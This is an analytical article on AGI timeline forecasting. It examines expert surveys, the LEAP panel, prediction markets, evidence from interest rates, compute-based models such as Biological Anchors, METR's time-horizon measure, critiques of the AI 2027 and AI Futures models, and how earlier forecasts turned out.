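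Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He is moderately confident about pooling the two questions, mainly because journalists quote the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. Pooling prevents this selective quoting, but it produces a date for an event that no respondent had in mind, so it seems better to quote both dates and say that they conflict.

His strongest recommendation is to show how far apart the researchers are. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, the answers form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, so few respondents gave an answer close to the average of about 50%. The confidence band around AI Impacts' 2023 curve is narrow despite this disagreement because it shows how precisely the survey measured the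 average, and the survey had 2,778 respondents.

### The LEAP panel

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round, while the Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to the same panel, called LEAP, every month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments. The institute also questions members of the public for comparison.

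Surveying the same people again makes it easier to tell whether opinions have changed or only the sample has. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes were small for nine months of rapid progress, and about three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

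The spring wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, also produced the conditional AGI forecast of 2050. Multiplying the published points by the 80% chance that the condition holds gives the overall chances:

| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, midway between the last two rows. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional median must also be later than 2047.

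Multiplying medians can give a misleading answer, though. For example, three panellists might give AGI a 100%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panellist's two answers gives 20%, 40% and 27%, and the median of those is 27%. The institute could find its panel's actual median by combining each panellist's answers in this way first.

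LEAP's date is also surprisingly late compared with the AI Impacts one. HLMI is the harder target, because it covers every task, including plumbing and surgery, while LEAP's AGI only has to do desk work. Yet the date for HLMI is about 15 years earlier, even though the researchers gave it some 16 months before the panel gave its own. Several differences might explain this. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale at a reasonable price, and the panel has to agree that it exists. The panel includes economists and other non-engineers. AI Impacts averages probabilities, while the institute takes medians. These all seem relevant, but it isn't clear that they account for the full 15 years.

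The panel's experts also disagree with one another. Sarma and colleagues note that in 2025 a quarter of them saw at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous open problems in mathematics. Another quarter put the chance at 30% or less.

The LEAP question that critics objected to offered three scenarios for 2030. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and collapses years of research into days and weeks. These percentages were actually predictions of how the panel would vote. A panellist who is certain that 2030 will look moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid while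 giving it no chance. One participating forecaster later admitted misreading the question.

The institute accepted that point, but a second complaint remains in dispute. Even the "slow" scenario described AI that could do much of a research assistant's or software engineer's work, and panellists could not choose anything slower. Defenders replied that the panel put only 28% on the slow scenario, so few people can have wanted a slower one. The critic had the stronger argument. The defenders' reply is not evidence about the question, because they could have defended it whatever the result. If 95% had gone to the slow scenario, they could just as easily have said that the panel had seen through the wording.

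### Metaculus and the trouble with distant prizes

Unlike both surveys, Metaculus lets anyone join and change a forecast on any day. Each user submits a probability distribution over dates. The site averages users' latest distributions, giving more weight to recent ones, and publishes the median of the combined distribution. This makes the figure much more current than a survey published 21 months late. But the median can also move because different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind.

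The median forecast for Metaculus's harder AGI question was about 2040 at the end of 2022. Sarma and colleagues report a median of about 2033 in early 2026, and an undated copy of the question list gives November 2030. Metaculus users, like the researchers, have moved to earlier dates. Their forecasts are now much earlier than both the AI Impacts and the LEAP dates, partly because Metaculus defines AGI more narrowly.

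Forecasting sites try to reward accuracy with scoring rules that give forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. A simple rule penalises a forecaster by the square of her error. If she believes an event is 30% likely and says so, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If she says 50% instead, it is 0.25. That difference of 0.04 is enough to keep people careful when the question resolves next month and they face hundreds like it. But a question about 2050 won't be scored until 2050, so the rule does little to deter someone who wants attention today from exaggerating.

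Questions that stay open until AGI arrives can also bias published forecasts toward earlier dates, because a forecaster gets her score soon only if AGI comes soon. If she cares mainly about her ranking over the next five years, she does best by concentrating her forecast on those years, since a score she receives later won't affect that ranking. Many people forecast out of curiosity and ignore these incentives, so weak incentives don't prove that the forecasts are bad, but they do mean that little corrects a bad forecast.

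Betting with real money does less to make prices accurate when a contract takes years to pay out, because traders can earn interest elsewhere. Take a contract that pays $1 in 14 years if AGI has arrived, and suppose every trader knows the true chance is 50%. Someone who buys at 40 cents can expect 50 cents back, a return of 1.6% a year, which is less than a safe bond paying 4%. Buying beats the bond only below 50 / 1.04^14, or about 29 cents, and betting against AGI beats it only when the price is above about 71 cents. Between those prices, no trader has a financial reason to correct the price, so an observer can learn very little from it.

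The band narrows if the exchange pays interest on stakes, or if the contract pays out as soon as AGI arrives. Even then, someone who wins a bet on AGI collects in a world that AGI has changed, where she may be dead or so rich that the winnings are trivial. Manifold avoids the lost interest by using play money, but this removes most of the financial incentive to be right.

### What interest rates can reveal

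Some economists infer investors' expectations about AGI from long-term interest rates. They argue that people who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to die soon have even less. When people save less and borrow more, interest rates rise. So if investors expected AGI within a few decades, whether they thought it would enrich them or kill them, long-term rates after inflation should be high. Those rates have been fairly low, so these economists conclude that investors don't expect AGI that soon.

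A textbook model of saving can quantify this. In the simplest version, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. The real interest rate then equals people's impatience plus the growth rate of their consumption, so 1% impatience and 2% growth give a rate of 3%. AGI might kill a bond's owner, or make her so rich that the money is worthless to her, before the bond pays out in T years. If the probability of this is p, the bond loses a fraction p of its value today, and its yearly interest rate has to rise by −ln(1 − p) / T to compensate.

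For a 30-year bond, a 20% chance of such an outcome adds 0.7 percentage points to the rate, and a 50% chance adds 2.3. If investors shared the median LEAP expert's view, which works out at about a 48% chance by 2056, it would add 2.2 points. These figures assume the most dramatic kind of AGI. If AGI doubled everyone's consumption instead, the same 48% chance would add only 0.9 points.

Interest rates often move by one or two percentage points for reasons unrelated to AGI. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from below zero at the end of 2021 to more than 2% in autumn 2023. Most of that rise came before ChatGPT was released, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. An observer who doesn't know what the rate would be without AGI can't identify an AGI effect of one or two percentage points.

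The argument is much stronger against extreme views. An 80% chance of a transformation within ten years would add 16 percentage points to the ten-year rate, but American real rates have stayed in the low single digits. Investors as a group clearly do not expect explosive growth or extinction by the mid-2030s, though they could still think AGI has a substantial chance of arriving by mid-century.

Low rates might also fail to reflect what investors believe. In the model, savers expect to share in the new wealth. An office worker who thinks AGI will take her job and enrich somebody else should save more, which pushes rates down. Investors who do expect AGI may also be too few to move the market, since betting on higher rates ties up money for years. Defenders of the argument fairly reply that a trader can profit before AGI arrives by selling once other investors adopt her view and rates rise,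 though this has to happen before she runs out of money.

Share prices are no easier to interpret. AI stocks could boom because investors expect AGI, or because they expect companies to sell a lot of useful software and the chips to run it. Higher interest rates would also reduce the present value of those companies' future profits, so even an investor convinced that AGI is coming could not be sure whether share prices should rise or fall.

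## Models that extrapolate from computing power and task length

Modellers take a measurable quantity that has grown steadily, such as the computing power used to train AI, estimate how much of it AGI would need, and calculate when the trend will reach that amount. They can get the growth rate from data, but not the amount AGI would need, because nobody has built AGI.

### Biological Anchors

The best-known early model is Ajeya Cotra's. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, asked her in 2020 to report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, by estimating when a developer could afford the computation to train it.

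Cotra used biology to estimate the amount of computation, since the human brain shows that some finite amount is enough to produce general intelligence. But it isn't obvious how much computation went into "training" a brain. One could count everything a person's brain does between birth and the age of 32, or everything that all nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. Or one could imagine an artificial network as powerful as a brain and estimate how much data it would need. Cotra weighted six such estimates, which she called anchors. The figures below are in arithmetic operations and come from a summary by Epoch AI. For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations.

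| Anchor | Median estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

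"Horizon" here means how much experience the network needs before the training process can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. It is at most 17 minutes for the short anchor, 12 days for the medium one and 32 years for the long one. (METR's "time horizon" is a different quantity.)

Cotra combined the anchors into one distribution for the computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, then projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. From 2025, the largest training budget would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Together, these trends give the computation a developer could afford in any year, converted to the equivalent amount with 2020 methods. The model's probability of transformative AI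 by that year is the share of the distribution below that amount.

The resulting probabilities were about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many inputs were still changing and asked readers not to share just the key charts on social media.

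In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast ten years earlier, to about 2040. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from about 15%) and 60% by 2050. Some of the change came from surprisingly fast progress, but the main reason was that she was now forecasting a different, less demanding event. She had originally pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because such a system could soon help build the rest.

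The main objection to the model was that the anchors are arbitrary. The largest is about ten trillion times the smallest, and the evolutionary one treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, didn't trust them as evidence of how much computation a machine would need. He also expected researchers to find a new approach, which a smooth rate of algorithmic improvement could not represent. Similarly, nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 at any price.

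The biggest problem in Cotra's forecast turned out to be the rate of algorithmic progress, the input on which she said she had spent the least time. She took it mainly from one paper about image recognition and then lowered it, arriving at about 30% a year. Epoch AI later estimated about 200% a year for frontier AI. The choice of anchors mattered less. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective by Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, notes that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast date.

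Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that "effective compute", or computation adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Getting from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor takes about 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. John Crox graded a 2023 extension of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, and found that using Epoch AI's numbers moved the extension's forecast from 2043 to 2030. Alexander points out that 2030 matches current opinion. This agreement is encouraging for the method, but current opinion is also untested.

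### How METR measures task length

Cotra's model provides little information about what AI can do before it reaches the model's final threshold. METR measures those capabilities more directly, mostly on software tasks.

It begins by timing skilled people on tasks that take them anywhere from seconds to many hours. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

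P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *h* is 16 hours, the AI completes about half of the tasks that take a person two working days. The AI may finish them much faster.

The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos preview model at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about three hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, *k* is about 0.84, and the curve predicts that Mythos will complete 85% of two-hour tasks and 24% of 64-hour tasks.

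METR plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. A straight line therefore means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. In METR's January 2026 table, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024, so forecasters have to decide how much of the past to use. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively.

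### From 16 hours to a working year

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. The horizon has to double about seven times to grow from 16 hours to 2,000 (log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 6.97). Counting from March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos, the horizon reaches a working year in late 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, in mid-2028 if it takes four months, and in late 2029 if it takes 196 days.

The starting point is uncertain too, because METR's interval for Mythos runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. And a forecaster might think that a year is too short a task, and ask for three years (6,000 hours) instead. The table shows how the date changes:

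| Target | Doubling time | From 55 hours | From 16 hours | From 8.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 89 days | June 2027 | November 2027 | February 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | 4 months | December 2027 | July 2028 | October 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | 196 days | December 2028 | December 2029 | June 2030 |
| 6,000 hours | 89 days | November 2027 | April 2028 | July 2028 |
| 6,000 hours | 4 months | June 2028 | January 2029 | May 2029 |
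| 6,000 hours | 196 days | November 2029 | October 2030 | April 2031 |

The dates cover almost four years, from June 2027 to April 2031, and most of the spread comes from the doubling time, because an error in it is repeated at every doubling. Tripling the target adds only 1.6 doublings, or about five months at the fastest rate and ten at the slowest.

The forecast date also depends on the reliability required. A working year is more than nine doublings from Mythos's 80% horizon of about three hours. At four months per doubling, AI would reach it in April 2029 instead of July 2028. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also used the 80% standard, but its target was month-long tasks, the point at which the author thought AI research might start to speed up substantially. At 170 days per doubling, AI was four years from that target. The author wasn't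 very confident in this estimate, because growth in computing power would probably slow towards the end of those four years, while horizons might begin to grow faster than exponentially.

These calculations all have uncertain starting points. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A tester needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds half the time, and METR's suite has few tasks long enough that a model like Mythos fails them. The point where the fitted curve crosses 50% therefore depends on a handful of results, which is why the interval is so wide and why "at least 16 hours" describes the result better than "16 hours". Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because somebody has to find out how long they take a skilled person. Until METR or someone else adds them, outsiders can't easily check whether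 the seven doublings are happening.

### Why a year of software work is not AGI

An AI that reaches 2,000 hours on this measure completes half of the software tasks that would take a person a working year, provided the tasks resemble METR's. Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the answer. A programmer who spends a year on a project also has to find out what the customer wants and notice when the plan no longer makes sense. Most definitions of AGI also cover occupations other than programming, and the horizon could be very different for work such as graphic design or forecasting.

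A longer task isn't always harder for an AI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) argues that current AI can often complete enormous software engineering jobs if the result is easy to check. An AI that can test its own work can keep correcting mistakes, so a long job may be little more than a series of short ones. A short task with no clear test of success could be harder. An AI's measured horizon also depends on whose times are used. METR timed skilled people who were unfamiliar with the particular tasks. An expert who already knew the code would finish sooner, so using that expert's times would make the AI's horizon shorter.

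But AGI may not need a horizon of a year. Alexander points out that companies can split most long projects into shorter pieces, and that employees often leave mid-project and hand their work to someone else. If a chain of people who each work for a few months can do valuable research, perhaps a chain of AIs can too. This is a fair reason to doubt the 2,000-hour target, though it doesn't establish what the target should be instead.

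### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model

All the dates in the table assume a constant doubling time. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in 2025 also allowed the doubling time to shrink. It forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder. The model gave roughly 40% weight to exponential growth in METR's 80% horizon and another 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

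In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique based on a reading of the model's code. The main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. The total is a geometric series:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

An infinite number of doublings therefore fits into 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite, whatever its starting length. This makes the forecast date surprisingly insensitive to assumptions that ought to matter. One of the two main forecasters thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland thought it needed ten years, 80 times as long. Starting from the model's 15 minutes, and before any allowance for AI speeding up research, Lifland's higher requirement adds more than two years on the exponential curve but less than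 eight months on the superexponential one. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

titotal acknowledged that a curve with an absurd endpoint can still be a good approximation for a few years, but argued that there should be strong reasons to choose it. The best reason given for the curve was that longer tasks need fewer new skills, so going from a week to a year may be easier than going from an hour to a week. titotal found this underdeveloped and thought the data couldn't settle the matter. METR had only 11 data points at the time, and titotal fitted two superexponential curves to them, each with three parameters. The curves fit almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

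The original model included no uncertainty in the 10% figure, although it was one of the inputs that mattered most. The "exponential" option was not really exponential either, because it included a separate speed-up from AI helping with research. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was at least 60% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster.

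titotal also objected to the way the team had presented the model. The write-up described fitting a curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. A widely shared graph of rising time horizons, which Alexander called *AI 2027*'s prediction, had not come from the model at all. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling where the model used 10%.

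Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph did not represent a typical run of the model, apologised for it and promised corrections. They also dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve and accepted that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. A revised version, which Lifland had already prepared, treated the 10% as uncertain. Its two methods gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, and still gave about a 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

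Lifland and Kokotajlo did not concede the main point in dispute, which was whether to model factors for which there is little data. They argued that leaving out a factor that probably matters is also a choice, and usually a worse one. Lifland said that even with no built-in acceleration, his model gave a more than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He and Kokotajlo called their model the "least bad" available and asked what people should use instead. titotal replied that people should look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty and should not base life decisions on shoddy models.

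titotal was right about the curve, and the authors have since moved some way towards that view. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project listed "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, including that disagreement about superexponential growth can lead to vastly different predictions. The authors' question was also reasonable, though. Somebody who throws out the model still has to decide how likely a superhuman coder is by 2027, and an unexplained guess is harder to criticise than 300 lines of published code.

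### The AI Futures Model

The team replaced the *AI 2027* model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. In the first, growing effective compute lets AI take over more and more coding, until it becomes an automated coder. In the second, AI improves at research taste, the ability to choose which experiments to run. In the third, AI does most of the research that produces better AI, and the model tracks this feedback loop through TED-AI, which matches top human experts, to superintelligence.

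A computer repeats the calculation many times with different inputs, and the spread of dates becomes the forecast. Some inputs, such as growth in computing power, have decent data behind them, but others are largely judgement. One of these is how much more a top researcher's taste is worth than a typical one's, which the three authors put at four or slightly more. Another is how quickly research taste improves as AI becomes more capable. Their estimates of that ranged from 2.3 to 3, even after Lifland raised his in response to a forthcoming study.

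The model originally used METR's time horizon to decide how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The August 2026 update added two alternatives. The authors prefer the one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

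5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

That puts an automated coder in about May 2028. The full model has more moving parts but gives similar results. Changing Kokotajlo's inputs one at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | Date |
|---|---|
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model's median case | September 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift is already 4 | September 2027 |
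| Uplift is only 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

The level needed for an automated coder matters much less with uplift than with time horizons, which is one stated reason for preferring uplift. But the forecast then depends heavily on present-day uplift, which is hard to measure. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. When uplift is close to 1, a small measurement error has a large effect. At five months per doubling, the difference between 1.04 and 1.2 shifts the forecast by almost a year.

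The growth rate is no more certain. The forecasters compared Anthropic's survey result of 4 with a result of 1.25 from seven months earlier, which implies that the excess over 1 was doubling every two months. They lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos was above the company's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The two survey results aren't strictly comparable, because the 1.25 was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 was a geometric mean.

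The other alternative uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and was rising by about 15 points a year. The method extends this relationship to a guess at how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. It projects that revenue growth will slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. At those rates, a guess that is ten times too low makes the date 14 to 17 months too early. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and the method leaves both out.

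All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, so he found the agreement striking and became slightly more confident in his forecast. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and fed them into the same projection of AI capabilities. A mistake in that projection would affect every date. The authors say they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

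Lifland and Halstead then adjust the model's output by hand. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. Halstead thought these were too high and cut them to 60% and 80%. More data won't necessarily make the forecast narrower. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that if progress is slower than expected, the remaining probability spreads over more distant years, when computing power and the number of researchers will probably be growing more slowly.

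### What a model adds to judgement

A good model shows what a date depends on. Cotra had written down every step, including the ones she had barely researched, so Crox could find the faulty input in the Biological Anchors family and replace it, which is impossible with a survey answer of "2050". Models also show which disagreements matter. If the doubling time is constant, assuming that AGI needs a three-year horizon rather than a one-year horizon delays the forecast by a few months.

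Some of the inputs to these models deserve confidence. Sarma and colleagues at RAND argue that trends in computing power have predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. They also want independent researchers to challenge the models' assumptions and compare their predictions with events, as happens in climate science. A commenter on Cotra's announcement had already likened her framework to a climate model. The comparison is too generous in one respect, because climate scientists can check their models against decades of temperatures, while AGI modellers have no arrival dates to check against.

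A calculation can make guesses look like measurements. Cotra published tools that let readers change her assumptions, but these still gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. By 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had identified part of the reason, which was that the model used single values for the rates of algorithmic progress and falling prices when it should have used ranges. Although the model's forecast spanned decades, it left out much of the uncertainty about the input that turned out to matter most.

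It can also be unclear what a model's forecast assumes. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supporting documents implied they did, but some authors had assumed they didn't. The team now says its forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

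## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive for about seventy years. The old predictions were far too early, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Forecasters have also begun to score themselves on smaller questions, such as how well AI will do on a test by the end of the year. Recent forecasts of AI progress have more often underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

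### Dates that passed

Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* reports that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", told the Rockefeller Foundation that ten men working for two months would make "a significant advance" in areas such as machine use of language.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, about thirty years late. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years," of any work a man can do.

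Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

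Simon's twenty-year deadline passed in 1985, and his prediction was plainly wrong. Other famous predictions are harder to judge. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His wording allowed up to a 50% chance of being wrong, so one miss is weak evidence about his judgement.

These predictions are also famous partly because they were extreme. When the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, their median estimate was that machines would reach adult human intelligence in about fifty years. That was probably too early as well, but by much less than Simon's date.

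The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts that have not yet come due. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the "singularity", when machine intelligence vastly exceeds our own, in 2045. His earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made many predictions for 2009 and 2019, and graders have disagreed about how many came true. Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and found 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, judged fewer than half of the predictions for 2009 to be true. Another group of volunteers later judged most of the predictions for 2019 false. Many of these predictions were about consumer gadgets, though, so their accuracy is weak evidence about his forecast for 2029.

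### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to study such predictions as a group in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, which first appeared in 2012. They used a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to 1950, funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Of these statements, 95 gave some kind of timeline for human-level AI.

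Few of the 95 predictions gave a clear date, so Armstrong and Sotala had to convert each one to a single year. They used the midpoint when a prediction gave a range, and the median expert's estimate when a source reported several opinions. When a prediction was about childlike AI or superintelligence instead of human-level AI, they used its date unchanged. Some of these choices could move a prediction by a decade or more. For example, "within thirty years" becomes thirty years if read as a deadline and fifteen if read as a range.

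The predictions disagreed by many decades, but more than a third of them put AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Twenty years is a comfortable forecast to make because it is soon enough to interest people but far enough away that the forecaster won't be embarrassed if it is wrong. If people in every decade predict AI in twenty years, the predicted date moves ten years later each decade.

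Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular explanation for optimistic dates, sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They compared each predicted date with the year in which the predictor could expect to die. If the law held, the predicted dates would bunch up shortly before the expected deaths, but they found no such pattern. This fits with the cluster at 15 to 25 years, because a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old who both say "twenty years" are predicting AI at very different points relative to their expected deaths.

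Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions look just like everybody else's, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that their dataset had no column for whether somebody was an expert. They had apparently used a column for how the person had reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. This put 62 predictions in the expert group and 33 in the non-expert group. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec appeared in both groups, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that they had made an error.

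Sarma and colleagues still cited the finding in 2026, after the correction, as evidence that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". That may be true, but the study it came from can't show it. The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years still holds, because it doesn't depend on the mislabelled column.

The sample has problems too. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy found in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016) that about 70% of a later version of the collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. These people read and influenced one another, so the 95 predictions contain far fewer than 95 independent opinions. People who expected AI in 300 years also had little reason to publish a date, so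 the dataset would miss most of them.

### Recent forecasts were mostly too cautious

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

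The institute's expert panel made a similar mistake in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the panel had to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Before the survey closed, the Mythos preview had already exceeded three hours.

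The same panellists forecast when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Getting from 1.5 hours to 8 takes about 2.4 doublings, or about ten months if each doubling takes four months. The experts' median forecast therefore implied that progress would slow down a lot.

Todd, who sits on the panel himself, covered more forecasts of this kind in his October 2026 review. The table gives the main results:

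| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
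| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that what a company leader promises within six months will take six to eighteen months to arrive.

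The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems, though mathematicians may take years to validate it. In November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Anthropic's Claude. If either proof holds up, the survey's median was about 28 years too late.

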